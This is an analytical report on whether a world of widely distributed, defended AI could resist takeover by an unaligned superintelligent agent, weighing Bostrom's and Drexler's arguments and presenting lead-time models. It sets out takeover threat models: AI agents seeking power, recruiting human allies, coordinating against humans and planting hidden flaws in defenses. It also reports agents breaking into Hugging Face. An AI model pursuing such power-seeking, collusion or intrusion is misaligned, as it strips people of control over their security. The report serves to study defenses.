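# Can a world with widely distributed AI resist takeover by a superintelligent agent?

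## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial agent gains control of the world's decisive resources against people's will, and they cannot reverse it. The usual proposal for preventing one is to solve AI alignment, which means building AI systems whose goals match those of the people they affect. Some writers think people might be safe even where alignment fails, because a world full of capable AI systems, most of them working for people, could hold off the few that have goals of their own.

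Suppose that a superintelligent agent wants things that people do not want. Thousands of other AI systems of similar ability work in laboratories, banks, power companies and armies, and people have had time to prepare with those systems' help. Can the agent still take over?

Superintelligent-level capability is performance far above the best humans at a task, whether or not the system has goals of its own. For example, a program could design drugs far better than any chemist without having goals. A superintelligent agent has such capabilities and also plans and acts over time toward its own goals. It is unaligned if those goals differ from the goals of the people affected. An agent devoted to computing the digits of pi is unaligned with nearly everyone, even though it bears them no malice.

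### The classic case for takeover

The best-known argument that such an agent would win comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues, roughly, that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to seek power, and that an agent's ability could rise very fast, which could leave it far ahead of everyone else. It could then put itself in charge for good.

Bostrom developed the part about goals in an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He first argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill does not in itself make an agent kind. He then argues for instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals and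 situations that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and more resources.

The agent that computes pi has a reason to stay on, because it computes no more digits if someone switches it off. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal, because its future self would then neglect pi. Better reasoning, better machines and more raw material would all let it compute more digits. People are a possible threat to the agent, and they are also made of matter that it could put to other uses.

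Philosophers still argue about how much the thesis proves. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support the argument. Bostrom's own caveat matters more here. His most alarming conclusion, that the agent would want unlimited resources, concerns an agent without serious rivals. He grants that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and that such rivals complicate the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands. So the thesis most clearly implies a motive for takeover when the agent is already far more powerful than everyone else.

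How might it outgrow them? Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here, I is the system's intelligence, O is the skill-weighted effort that goes into improving it, which Bostrom calls optimization power, and R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human engineers. After a point he calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, and each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next.

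One of his illustrations shows how sharp the change could be. Suppose that outside effort alone doubles the system's ability every 18 months, and that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to ability. Then dI/dt = cI, where c is ln 2 / 18 per month. Now add the system's own effort, and let it equal I. The equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. If the clock starts at the crossover, where I = c, the solution is

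I(t) = c·e^(ct) / (2 − e^(ct))

The next doubling takes about 7.5 months instead of 18. Ability has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, when the formula's denominator reaches zero and ability becomes infinite. A real system would hit physical limits first. Bostrom offers the model as an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions. With constant recalcitrance, the same feedback gives ordinary exponential growth.

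The speed of the rise to superintelligence affects how far the leading project gets ahead of its competitors. Bostrom finds that with strategically important technologies of the past, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If the rise takes days or weeks, the first project finishes before the second has begun. If it takes decades, many projects rise together and perhaps none gets an overwhelming lead. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage".

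Whether an agent has a decisive strategic advantage depends on both the agent and its surroundings. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose 2019 proposal is the fullest early statement of the case for a prepared world, builds on the same point. He distinguishes supercapabilities, which are enormous by present standards, from superpowers, which exceed what the rest of the world can do combined.

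Historical parallels for a decisive advantage are disputed. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Others replied that the Spanish owed much to disease and to the many local rebels who joined them. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered later that this hardly helps the defenders, since an AI could also play human factions against one another. Another participant thought that the United States could have used its monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945 to dominate the world. Someone else doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing. Both examples suggest that superior weapons matter most against opponents who are divided or have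 no answer to them, but they are little guide to what happens when opponents hold weapons of the same kind.

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that if an artificial system gained such an advantage, many of the restraints that might keep humans from using it would not apply. Human governments have reasons to hold back, and few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

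The last step is the singleton, which Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. An agency with a decisive lead could stop everyone else from catching up, and with good enough surveillance its rule might last indefinitely. When one state goes bad today, others can overtake it, take in its refugees or intervene, but under a bad singleton nobody would be left to do so.

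The concept of a singleton covers more than machine dictatorship. It also includes a democratic world republic, or a world of many independent agents who all enforce one moral code. People who jointly built strong enough defenses might therefore end up forming a singleton. That would not be a takeover in the sense used here, as long as they kept control of it.

### Three worlds that are easy to confuse

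Much of the disagreement about takeover comes from people picturing different worlds. In Bostrom's classic case, one AI is more capable than everyone else combined. His conclusion that such an AI could take over is hard to dispute, and people mostly disagree about whether that situation would ever arise.

Companies and governments could all be using capable AI systems to write software, trade shares and run factories before anyone has rebuilt the world's defenses with an AI attack in mind. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, argues that people could lose in such a world even if no AI were smarter than a human. Karnofsky starts from a forecasting model in which training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. In his example, whoever trained the first human-level system, around 2036, could use the same computing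 power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, before the copies earn any money to rent more machines. The copies could recruit human allies, acquire property under those allies' names, and build up forces somewhere safe from shutdown.

Karnofsky considers the objection that many AIs in many hands would balance one another. He replies that this balance wouldn't help if the AIs had goals unlike ours and were willing to coordinate against us, because all the AIs would then be on one side and the humans on the other. He is right about that case, so the number of AI systems is no protection in itself. But the essay assumes coordination, "for some weird reason", to ask what would follow. Whether AI systems would in fact coordinate is a separate question, and much of the case for resistance depends on the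 answer.

The question concerns a world with many AIs and a prepared public. A prepared world has deployed strong, AI-designed defenses before a dangerous superintelligent agent acts. For example, the same attacker might target a regional power company in an unprepared world and in a prepared one. In the unprepared world, the company uses AI to forecast demand, but its control software has the same flaws it had ten years earlier. In the prepared world, AI systems have spent years attacking copies of that software and repairing what they broke, and engineers have practised running the grid by hand.

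Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, drew this contrast in the 2014 reading group. He thought a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world at that time, because the world was completely unprepared. He said he would be "quite surprised" if that were still true once human-level AI looked plausible. He was guessing how people would respond to a warning, and the world will be prepared only if they respond well.

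### Ideas from the study of war and peace

Political scientists have long studied how armed parties coexist without a higher authority, and the debate about AI draws on three of their ideas. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic treatment.

The offense-defense balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. Jervis asks whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage, and armies suffered heavy casualties for years over small stretches of ground.

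The balance matters for takeover because defenders can have far more resources than an attacker and still lose. Suppose an unaligned agent controls 10 percent of the world's resources and its opponents control the other 90. If it costs three dollars to stop each dollar of attack, the defenders need 30 percent of the world's resources and hold out easily. If it costs twelve, they need 120 percent, so they lose despite having nine times the attacker's wealth. This calculation is crude, since it treats the whole conflict as a single contest with one fixed cost ratio.

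A different problem, called the security dilemma, arises when both sides want only to be safe. Many of the steps that one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Bars on a house's windows protect the owner without threatening anyone else. But the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open was also strong enough to raid any other country's coast or cut off its trade, whatever the British intended. An AI system that finds software flaws in order to repair them raises the same problem, because its owner could use the flaws to break in.

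Strategic stability means that no capable actor gains by striking first. The opening of the First World War comes close to a controlled comparison, because the same governments faced the same crisis on land and at sea, and only the expected advantage of striking first differed. On land, each side believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization and gain a lead the other could not make up, so both were under strong pressure to attack. At sea, everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns made a first strike futile, and each navy prepared to defend itself. The armies were wrong, as trench warfare soon showed. Stability therefore depends on what the parties believe about attack and defense as well as on the facts, and an AI agent might misjudge its chances too.

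### What would count as resisting

In this report, a world resists takeover if people keep control of their security and their future even though unaligned agents continue to exist. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) discusses coexisting with superintelligent-level agents "that do not share our values". Such agents might own property, compete for business, cheat, and sometimes do serious damage, much as criminals and hostile states do now. The world has still resisted takeover if people can recover and continue to decide how they live.

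Two outcomes fall short of this even though no hostile agent ends up ruling. The first is that everyone is destroyed. Dominating the world is harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to survive its own attack and fend off later challengers, so defenders could deny every agent a decisive strategic advantage and still perish. The second is that people escape one agent by giving another permanent, unchecked power. They might be safe under such a guardian, but they would no longer control their future.

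For a prepared world to resist in this sense, the argument needs the following conditions to hold:

- No agent gets so far ahead that the others' capabilities stop mattering.
- People who start with most of the world's resources keep most of its influence.
- The AI systems that defend people do not join the attacker.
- Defense can win in every domain where a defeat would be decisive.
- People can detect threats and stop them without building a tyranny.
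- Capable agents and states prefer peace to a gamble on taking everything.

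## The argument that a prepared world could be safe

Drexler argues in a few pages of his 2019 report that a world with strong enough defenses need not fall to superintelligent agents that arrive later, even if nobody has aligned them. He describes something people could do, but doesn't predict that they will do it.

### Services before agents

The argument rests on Drexler's picture of advanced AI, which extrapolates from how people develop AI now instead of assuming that a superintelligent agent will one day appear. Developers build systems to perform tasks within limits of time and resources, and Drexler calls these tasks services. In a 2018 talk, he gave the example of a translation program that might draw on extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to improve its translations, but still do nothing except translate.

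AI research is also made up of tasks. Services could automate these one by one, so AI could improve quickly without any single system trying to improve itself. Drexler calls the end point "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that can do nearly any task, including building new services. Some of these systems would be agents, such as a self-driving car, which plans and acts but whose job ends when it reaches the destination. Drexler thinks people can do without an agent that pursues open-ended goals across the whole world.

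If he is right, defenders can get superintelligent-level help before a dangerous agent exists and without having to align one.

### Why superintelligence alone confers no superpower

Bostrom describes six areas, including hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation, in which an AI might have a "superpower". He too reserves the word for an ability well beyond everyone else's combined, so two agents cannot both have a superpower in the same area. Let A and B be the hacking abilities of two agents, and R the combined ability of everyone else. If A > B + R and B > A + R, adding the two inequalities gives 0 > 2R, which is impossible because R cannot be negative.

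An agent can therefore lose a superpower without changing. Suppose hacking ability could be measured on a single scale, and an agent scores 1,000 while everyone else together scores 100. The agent has a superpower. If people then put 500 defending systems to work, each with a score of 50, the rest of the world's combined score rises above 25,000 and the agent no longer has a superpower. It still has its supercapability, because it hacks as well as before.

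Abilities may not simply add up. A thousand average chess players voting on each move would probably still lose to the world champion. An agent may also win without being more capable than everyone else, because some attacks take far fewer resources than the defense against them. So Drexler's distinction removes one reason for thinking that a superintelligent agent must win, but he still has to show that the defenders could stop it.

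### The argument in five premises

Drexler does not number his steps. Put in order, they come to this:

1. AI services can reach a superintelligent level before any dangerous superintelligent agent acts.
2. When such an agent does appear, the world's other AI systems will together be more capable than it is, so it will hold no superpower.
3. People can use the services to design and deploy defenses in advance, without serious opposition.
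4. With enough resources behind them, those defenses can stop any attack that a hostile actor could physically mount.
5. People can keep the defenses effective by monitoring what others are physically able to do and stepping in when a threat develops.

Therefore, a superintelligent agent with different values need not be able to take over the world.

Drexler supports the second premise by pointing out that an AI system is software, which people can train and run as many times as they like. Whoever can build one dangerous system can usually build many equally capable ones for other purposes. He grants that rapid progress with private tools could leave one group far ahead, in which case the premise might fail.

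The conclusion follows if all five premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all five together about a 33 percent chance. People might still be safe for some other reason, so 33 percent is not an estimate of their chance of survival.

Drexler offers his plan as an alternative to building one aligned AI that takes control of the world for everyone's benefit. He thinks that no definition of human values would be generally accepted, that people wouldn't trust any system to run the world according to such a definition, and that powerful states would try to stop the attempt. Physical security requires less agreement, because people who disagree about almost everything else can still want not to be conquered.

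### Four steps to a prepared world

The plan has four steps. To see how they fit together, suppose an unaligned agent runs a delivery business and could use its drones to attack the transformers that a country's power grid depends on.

Preparation begins with a design contest in which AI systems on a red team invent attacks and others on a blue team invent defenses. Both teams need a good model of the physical world and a great deal of computing power. In the simulations, Drexler would give the attacker better technology and the defender more of it. The red team's drones might be faster and harder to detect than any real drone, while the blue team could have as many interceptors as it wanted. He thinks this is reasonable because a whole civilization could pay for the defense. The contest produces a catalogue of attacks and a set of defenses that withstood them. A design that stops 10,000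 simulated drones could still fail in reality if the simulation left out a weakness, such as a satellite signal that every interceptor relies on. The catalogue would also be useful to any attacker who stole it.

Governments and companies then deploy the winning designs, with more capacity than the contest required. In the example, they install enough interceptors to stop 20,000 drones. This extra capacity protects against error only if the installed system matches the one the blue team tested. Builders might cut costs or repeat the same hidden defect at every site. The interceptors might also be able to shoot down a neighboring country's aircraft, which would give that country a reason to arm itself.

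For surveillance, Drexler wants observers to collect enough information to set an upper limit on what each untrustworthy actor could physically do. They could count the motors and batteries an agent has bought, measure its factories, and conclude that it has at most 3,000 drones, without having to read its thoughts or guess its intentions. Observers would miss a threat if they set the limit too low, and treat innocent businesses as enemies if they set it too high. They could also mistakenly judge each actor separately. If three actors each have 9,000 drones, three times the estimate, defenders could easily stop any one fleet, but the combined 27,000 would break through.

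In the last step, enforcers use these limits to decide when to act and what to do. Drexler says that crude security measures might require harsh interventions or tight restrictions on everyone's resources, while better designs could be milder. For example, a rule could let each company own 5,000 drones and require an inspection before it bought more, rather than ban private drone fleets. Enforcers could act too late, react to a false alarm, or use their authority to suppress a competitor. Enforcement also depends on reliable information, so mistakes in surveillance can cause mistakes in enforcement.

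### Attacks that nobody has thought of

A design contest can test only attacks that people or AIs have invented. Suppose the red team tries 3,000 attacks and the blue team stops every one. If a real attack were a random draw from the same pool, we could be 95 percent confident that its chance of success was below about 0.1 percent, because at that success rate all 3,000 attacks would fail only about 5 percent of the time. But a superintelligent attacker would look for attacks the red team missed, so this estimate would not apply to it.

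Biasing the simulation helps only a little. Making known weapons stronger covers some surprises, but it can't add a weapon whose principle nobody has discovered. Drexler acknowledges that a thorough search would need something close to what Bostrom calls technological completion, at least on paper. Designers would have to work out nearly everything that physically possible technology can do. That is very demanding, and it is hard to see how they could know they had done it.

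Limits on physical resources give some protection even against unknown threats, because an agent without factories or raw materials cannot build a vast army of any kind. The protection is weakest against attacks that start small and grow, such as a new disease or a machine that copies itself. In a discussion of *Drexler on AI Risk*, a post about the 2019 report, one reader argued that terrorists might disguise a self-copying probe as a science project and send it to Jupiter. The reader thought protective systems would then have to cover everywhere people could reach and would eventually have to make decisions on their own, which would make them general AI agents. Surveillance could become enormous, as the objection implies, but it does not follow that the defenses need goals of their own, because a system can decide by itself whether to stop a probe and do nothing else.

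### Who gets to prepare without opposition?

Drexler makes a large assumption when he writes of "unopposed preparation." He argues that civilizations, like agents, can be expected to seek security, and that they could put enormous resources into it. But a civilization consists of competing governments and companies. Even if no dangerous AI agent exists yet, a government might see a worldwide defense system as a rival's attempt to dominate it. Drexler sets such political questions aside, which is fair when describing a possible world but leaves the third premise unsupported as a claim about ours.

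Drexler was more open in his earlier work about who would do the preparing. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he discussed assemblers, tiny machines that would build things from individual molecules. Some could copy themselves, and a dangerous kind might spread. He proposed "active shields", automated defenses that would hunt such machines as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Engineers and AI systems would develop these defenses by running both sides of an arms race inside sealed laboratories. The red-team and blue-team contest descends from this idea.

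In the book, Drexler gives the task to a "leading force", the group that first develops assemblers. He expected this group to have a temporary but overwhelming military advantage, and thought it would probably use its strength to stop opponents from catching up. If its AI systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, they would do a million years' worth of engineering in one year. The shields would then face only attackers who had gathered their resources in secret. In Bostrom's terms, the leading force has a decisive strategic advantage, so this early version of the argument relies on a situation that the later version hopes to avoid.

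Drexler wanted such a lead because he thought dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than the systems that could stop them, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The defenders would also need assemblers to build their shields, so the danger would come first. He proposed to get through this period by keeping assemblers in tiny sealed laboratories that would burn their contents if anyone broke in. He put little faith in a balance of power between rival states, because with technology this fast, a lag of a single day "could be fatal".

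The 2019 version drops the leading force but still has the timing problem. Suppose AI services become good enough to design the defenses in 2030, deployment takes six years, and a dangerous agent could act in 2033. The defenses would be ready in 2036, three years too late. People need the services early enough to finish the defenses before such an agent can act. A leading force could gain time by holding others back. Without one, rivals would have to agree to wait, or the work would have to go much faster.

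Critics also doubted that the shields would work. In a 1999 email exchange, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called them "a pipe dream". He thought they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but that replicators designed as weapons would win every time. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Major Technologies*, answered that effective weapons of this kind and effective immune systems both looked hard to build. His analysis was unfinished, but if he was right about the weapons, defenders are at less of a disadvantage than Drexler had feared.

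One of Drexler's ideas from 1986 does help with political opposition. He imagined a missile defense in space that would fire only at massive flights of missiles, whoever launched them, and that no general could command from day to day. It would protect both sides without threatening either, and he suggested that other countries could inspect its design and construction to check this. A rival might accept such a system more readily than an ordinary weapon, but would have to believe that the builders had left no way to take control later.

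### Must the designers already be trustworthy?

Systems with superintelligent-level abilities would design the defenses, and one of them might plant a hidden flaw, which seems to raise the alignment problem again. Drexler answers that people don't need to trust each system if they arrange the work well. In his arrangement, several systems propose designs, others compete to find faults, and people choose among the results. He argues that the conditions for collusion among such systems are easy to avoid.

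How much this helps depends on whether the critics make different mistakes. Suppose five critics each have a 60 percent chance of finding a flaw in the interceptors. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. If they share the same training data and blind spots, the chance could be close to 40 percent, which is little better than using a single critic. People can therefore use designs from a designer they don't fully trust only if they have a trustworthy way to check them.

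In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the services model with Drexler several times, described a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe individually, but less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He was particularly worried about an overseer, a service that assigns work to all the others. It would need broad knowledge of the world and have to follow complex plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them.

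A worldwide defense seems to need such an overseer. Someone or something must connect a report about batteries in one country with a drone order in another and decide what to do. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from smaller services with limited jobs. Their disagreement would then be about how much dividing the work reduces performance. Ngo thinks the loss could be large, because many complex tasks do not split into parts that people can understand. He compares such tasks to writing about Drexler's ideas, when he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind most of the time.

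He also expects pressure to take people out of the process. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice has no reason to keep checking it, and the company may end up telling its systems simply to maximize profit. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and takes it more seriously than other threats. Defense adds to the pressure, because an attack may leave no time for a committee to meet.

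### Agents arrived early

Drexler predicted that AI services would come first and general agents much later, which has proved only partly right. In *Book Review* (2019), the essayist Scott Alexander illustrated the prediction with Google Translate and the Go program AlphaGo. They were different systems, and there seemed no reason to write a single AI that did both jobs. If someone later built a dangerous agent, people could use superintelligent services to detect it, plan a response and design weapons against it.

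Alexander found this convincing, but several things still confused him. A task like planning a defense against nuclear attack has few past examples to learn from and seems to need general common sense. Agents might also be easier to train than services, especially in simulated worlds. He also wondered whether agency can be separated from thinking, since even a system that only reasons has to choose what to read and pay attention to. And if open-ended agents turned out to be more effective, he expected people to want to build them.

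Language models soon made some of these doubts look well founded. In a 2023 retrospective, Drexler said he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single general model now provided many. He thought people were still living in a world of AI services, and that the practical uses of these models mostly fit his account. But he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably build them. He also noted that a model able to imitate many kinds of people can imitate a hostile agent, even if it has no reason of its own to be hostile.

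By 2026, companies were selling agents that plan, use software tools and work through long assignments with little supervision. Drexler does not think these agents refute his argument. His essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026) treats such products as workflows for particular tasks, and he argues that an assignment with a deadline and a budget gives a system no reason to seek unlimited power. He produced the essay by editing a summary that the AI model Claude made of his earlier articles.

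That is a reasonable description of what customers ask for, but a limited goal does not always limit the means. An agent told to cut a company's computing bill by Friday could do it by breaking into someone else's servers. The order of arrival is also less favorable than the argument assumes, since capable agents are already on the market and nobody has deployed the kind of worldwide defense that Drexler describes. His first premise can still be true, because it concerns agents that are both superintelligent and dangerous, but it now depends on how quickly today's agents improve rather than on whether people choose to build agents.

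### The late pivot and the open questions

In his 2026 essay, Drexler changes the plan for preparing. He treats intelligence as a resource that people can direct, and would organize AI systems much as people organize a space program. Competing systems propose plans, people choose among them, specialized systems carry out the parts, and others monitor the results. The plan also includes cooperation between states that can't be confident of winning a race, and structured transparency, which means revealing specified facts while keeping other information private.

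Drexler also suggests that governments could turn to defense late. Leaders may go on competing for now while analysts quietly work out defensive plans. When events break the consensus in favor of competing, the plans are ready, and AI helps deploy the defenses quickly in a form that rivals can verify. He thinks this doesn't require a favorable political climate today, only some people who see the value of the work.

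A late turn is politically easier but leaves less time for deployment. In the earlier example, deployment began in 2030 and finished three years too late. If it begins in 2032 and still takes six years, it finishes five years too late. If AI cuts the work to one year, it finishes in 2033, just as the dangerous agent becomes able to act. Drexler's case therefore depends heavily on fast deployment, which includes building factories, installing equipment and reaching agreements between governments, as well as design work.

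In 2019 he said himself that his sketch raised more questions than he could explore. He left these open:

- What policies should the security services follow, and how should they enforce them physically?
- How firmly should a constitutional order be locked in?
- How many different systems of law could exist side by side under the same protection?
- By what technological path could the world reach this state safely?
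- How might powerful, cautious actors come to see their interests and options in a way that leads to widely approved outcomes?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has read Drexler's work on AI for more than a decade, thinks critics often dismiss it because they mistake it for something simpler. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, he describes Drexler's work as an attempt to show people what they could build, rather than a straight prediction. He calls the political part "strategic judo" because Drexler hopes to change the situation so that powerful actors push toward good outcomes for their own reasons.

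Cotton-Barratt also thinks Drexler says little about some important topics. He asks when people would still want agents if other powerful systems were available, how a world like this might go badly wrong, which actions now would make the most difference, and what to make of the trend toward very large models that only a few companies can afford to build. The last question bears on the second premise because, if two or three companies hold most of the world's AI capability, an agent that gains control of one of them may face much less opposition than Drexler's picture of many comparable systems suggests.

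## How far ahead one agent could get, and how much time defenders would have

Drexler's second premise is that the rest of the world's AI systems will together be more capable than any dangerous agent. This depends on how far ahead the agent is and how much of the world's computing hardware it controls. An agent with very little hardware could still match everyone else if its lead were long enough, and a simple model shows how long.

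### What a lead in time is worth

Suppose the useful work AI can do on a given chip doubles every D months, and an agent is L months ahead of everyone else. Each of its chips then does 2^(L/D) times as much work as anyone else's. If the doubling time is 4 months and the agent is 8 months ahead, it is two doublings ahead, so each of its chips does four times as much work.

Let s be the agent's share of the world's AI hardware. Its output equals everyone else's combined when s × 2^(L/D) = 1 − s, so the lead it needs is

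L = D × log₂((1 − s) / s)

An agent with 1 percent of the hardware faces opponents with 99 times as many chips, so to match them it must get 99 times as much out of each chip. That takes 6.6 doublings of ability, or a lead of about 26.5 months if ability doubles every four months and about three months if it doubles every two weeks.

| Agent's share of hardware | Work needed per chip, compared with others | Lead needed if D = 4 months | Lead needed if D = 0.5 months |
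|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 times | 39.9 months | 5.0 months |
| 1% | 99 times | 26.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 10% | 9 times | 12.7 months | 1.6 months |
| 25% | 3 times | 6.3 months | 0.8 months |

Doubling every four months is close to the recent rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimated that the cost of running a model of a given quality was falling about tenfold a year, which doubles the work per chip every 3.6 months. Doubling every two weeks is far faster and would require AI to speed up AI research enormously.

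The calculation also assumes that everyone else's hardware is used for defense, but most of it would be used for other work, such as answering customers' questions or writing software. If only 5 percent of the world's AI hardware were protecting people when the agent struck, an agent with 1 percent would need to be five times as productive per chip to match the defenders, which would take a lead of about nine months.

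A more basic assumption is that ability adds up, so that 99 ordinary chips do 99 times the work of one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, treats research tasks as complements, so slow progress on one task holds back the rest. This can hurt the attacker. Suppose a weapons project is half design and half testing, and its output is the harmonic mean of the speeds of the two halves. An agent that designs 99 times as fast as its rivals but tests no faster gets only 1.98 times their output. However fast it designs, it can't reach twice their output unless it also tests faster.

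The same failure can also hurt defenders. The model allows for parallel researchers duplicating one another's work. If the defenders' combined output grew only with the square root of their number, 99 equal units would do the work of about ten. An agent with 1 percent of the hardware would then need a lead of about 13 months instead of 26.5. So which side the simple model favors depends on whether the contest is decided by brilliant design, slow physical work, or sheer numbers.

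The model also measures ability with a single number, but an agent could be years ahead of its rivals at finding software flaws and no better than them at running a factory. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computational biology much more than drug development, which needs slow experiments. The lead that matters is therefore in the abilities the attack requires, and a general index may not show it.

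### How much AI other people have

The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one when its score is not significantly lower. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag would be six months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

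No company stayed in first place for long either. By Epoch's scores, the lead passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. Some of these margins were under one point, well within measurement error.

If D is four months, an agent with a four-month lead gets twice as much out of each chip as others do. It would still need a third of the world's AI hardware to match everyone else combined. On these figures, a small group with the best released model is far from having a decisive advantage.

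The lag between open models and the frontier varies with the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged it still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported a lag of six to seven months in hacking for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

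These figures probably understate the real gap. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. It also notes that the leading companies do not always release their best systems, and its table lists a Google DeepMind "AI co-mathematician" from May 2026 as unreleased. If a company used a model internally for six months before releasing it, its lead over the best open-weight model would be ten months rather than four. By the same calculation, the company's chips would be 5.7 times as productive, and 15 percent of the world's hardware would be enough to match the other 85 percent. Rival companies have unreleased models too, which shortens the lead over them but doesn't help a hospital or a small country.

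Even a released model may not be fully available to everyone. The developer of a closed model can decide who uses it, limit its strongest hacking functions to selected customers, or withdraw it. These limits can keep dangerous abilities from criminals, but they also exclude defenders who haven't been given access. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the attacking agents, which were among the most advanced in the world.

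Having a model is also different from having the hardware to run it at scale. The policy researcher Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the clusters that train the leading models may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Someone with eight chips in a basement can download the same open-weight model as a company with 400,000, but the company can run about 50,000 times as many copies, so two actors with equal access to a model can still have very unequal power.

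Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored about the same as Grok 4, which xAI released six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly one eighty-sixth of the perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, a figure Epoch marks as speculative. So a given level of ability soon takes far less computation to train, but only those who own the data centers can run enormous numbers of copies.

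An agent that gained control of a company with a quarter of the world's AI hardware would need a lead of only about six months at the recent rate of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centers across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. They mainly worry about people seizing power, but in the lead model the same policy would also limit the share of hardware that a single agent could capture.

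### Could AI research run away?

The reassuring figures all come from a period when people did most of the work of improving AI. If AI systems took over that work, the feedback in Bostrom's model could begin. Researchers call this feedback a software intelligence explosion when it runs on better software without additional hardware.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how far and how fast AI software would improve once an AI company could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. With the amount of hardware held fixed, the result depends on three quantities: how much these systems speed up software progress at first, whether each further improvement comes faster or slower than the one before, and how much room for improvement remains.

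They use r for the return to research effort. Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one, where p accounts for duplicated effort and for the limits of thinking without more experiments. If p is 1 and r is 1.2, their median estimate for r, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the last. If r is 0.8, each takes about 19 percent longer, so the explosion doesn't last. Their range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, covers both cases.

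They conclude that, after full automation, the explosion would probably (about 60 percent) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They give about a 20 percent chance to more than ten years of progress in one. By their own account, these estimates depend heavily on guesswork. The room for improvement is especially uncertain, with estimates ranging from a millionfold to 10¹⁶-fold.

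A small lead would matter more the faster research progressed. Suppose one company automates its research four months before the next, and a normal year of progress multiplies the work done per chip by ten. If progress stayed at the normal rate, the company would get about 2.2 times as much work from each chip as its rival by the time the rival automated too. If automation produced three years of progress per year, the company would get ten times as much, and an agent that controlled it would need about 9 percent of the world's hardware to match everyone else. At ten years of progress per year, the company would get about 2,150 times as much, and the agent would need less than 0.05 percent.

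Erdil and Barnett, two sceptics whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that such an explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. If they are right, an agent with 1 percent of the hardware could not get far enough ahead this way, but an agent with 10 percent still could. Even a modest explosion would therefore be dangerous if hardware were concentrated enough.

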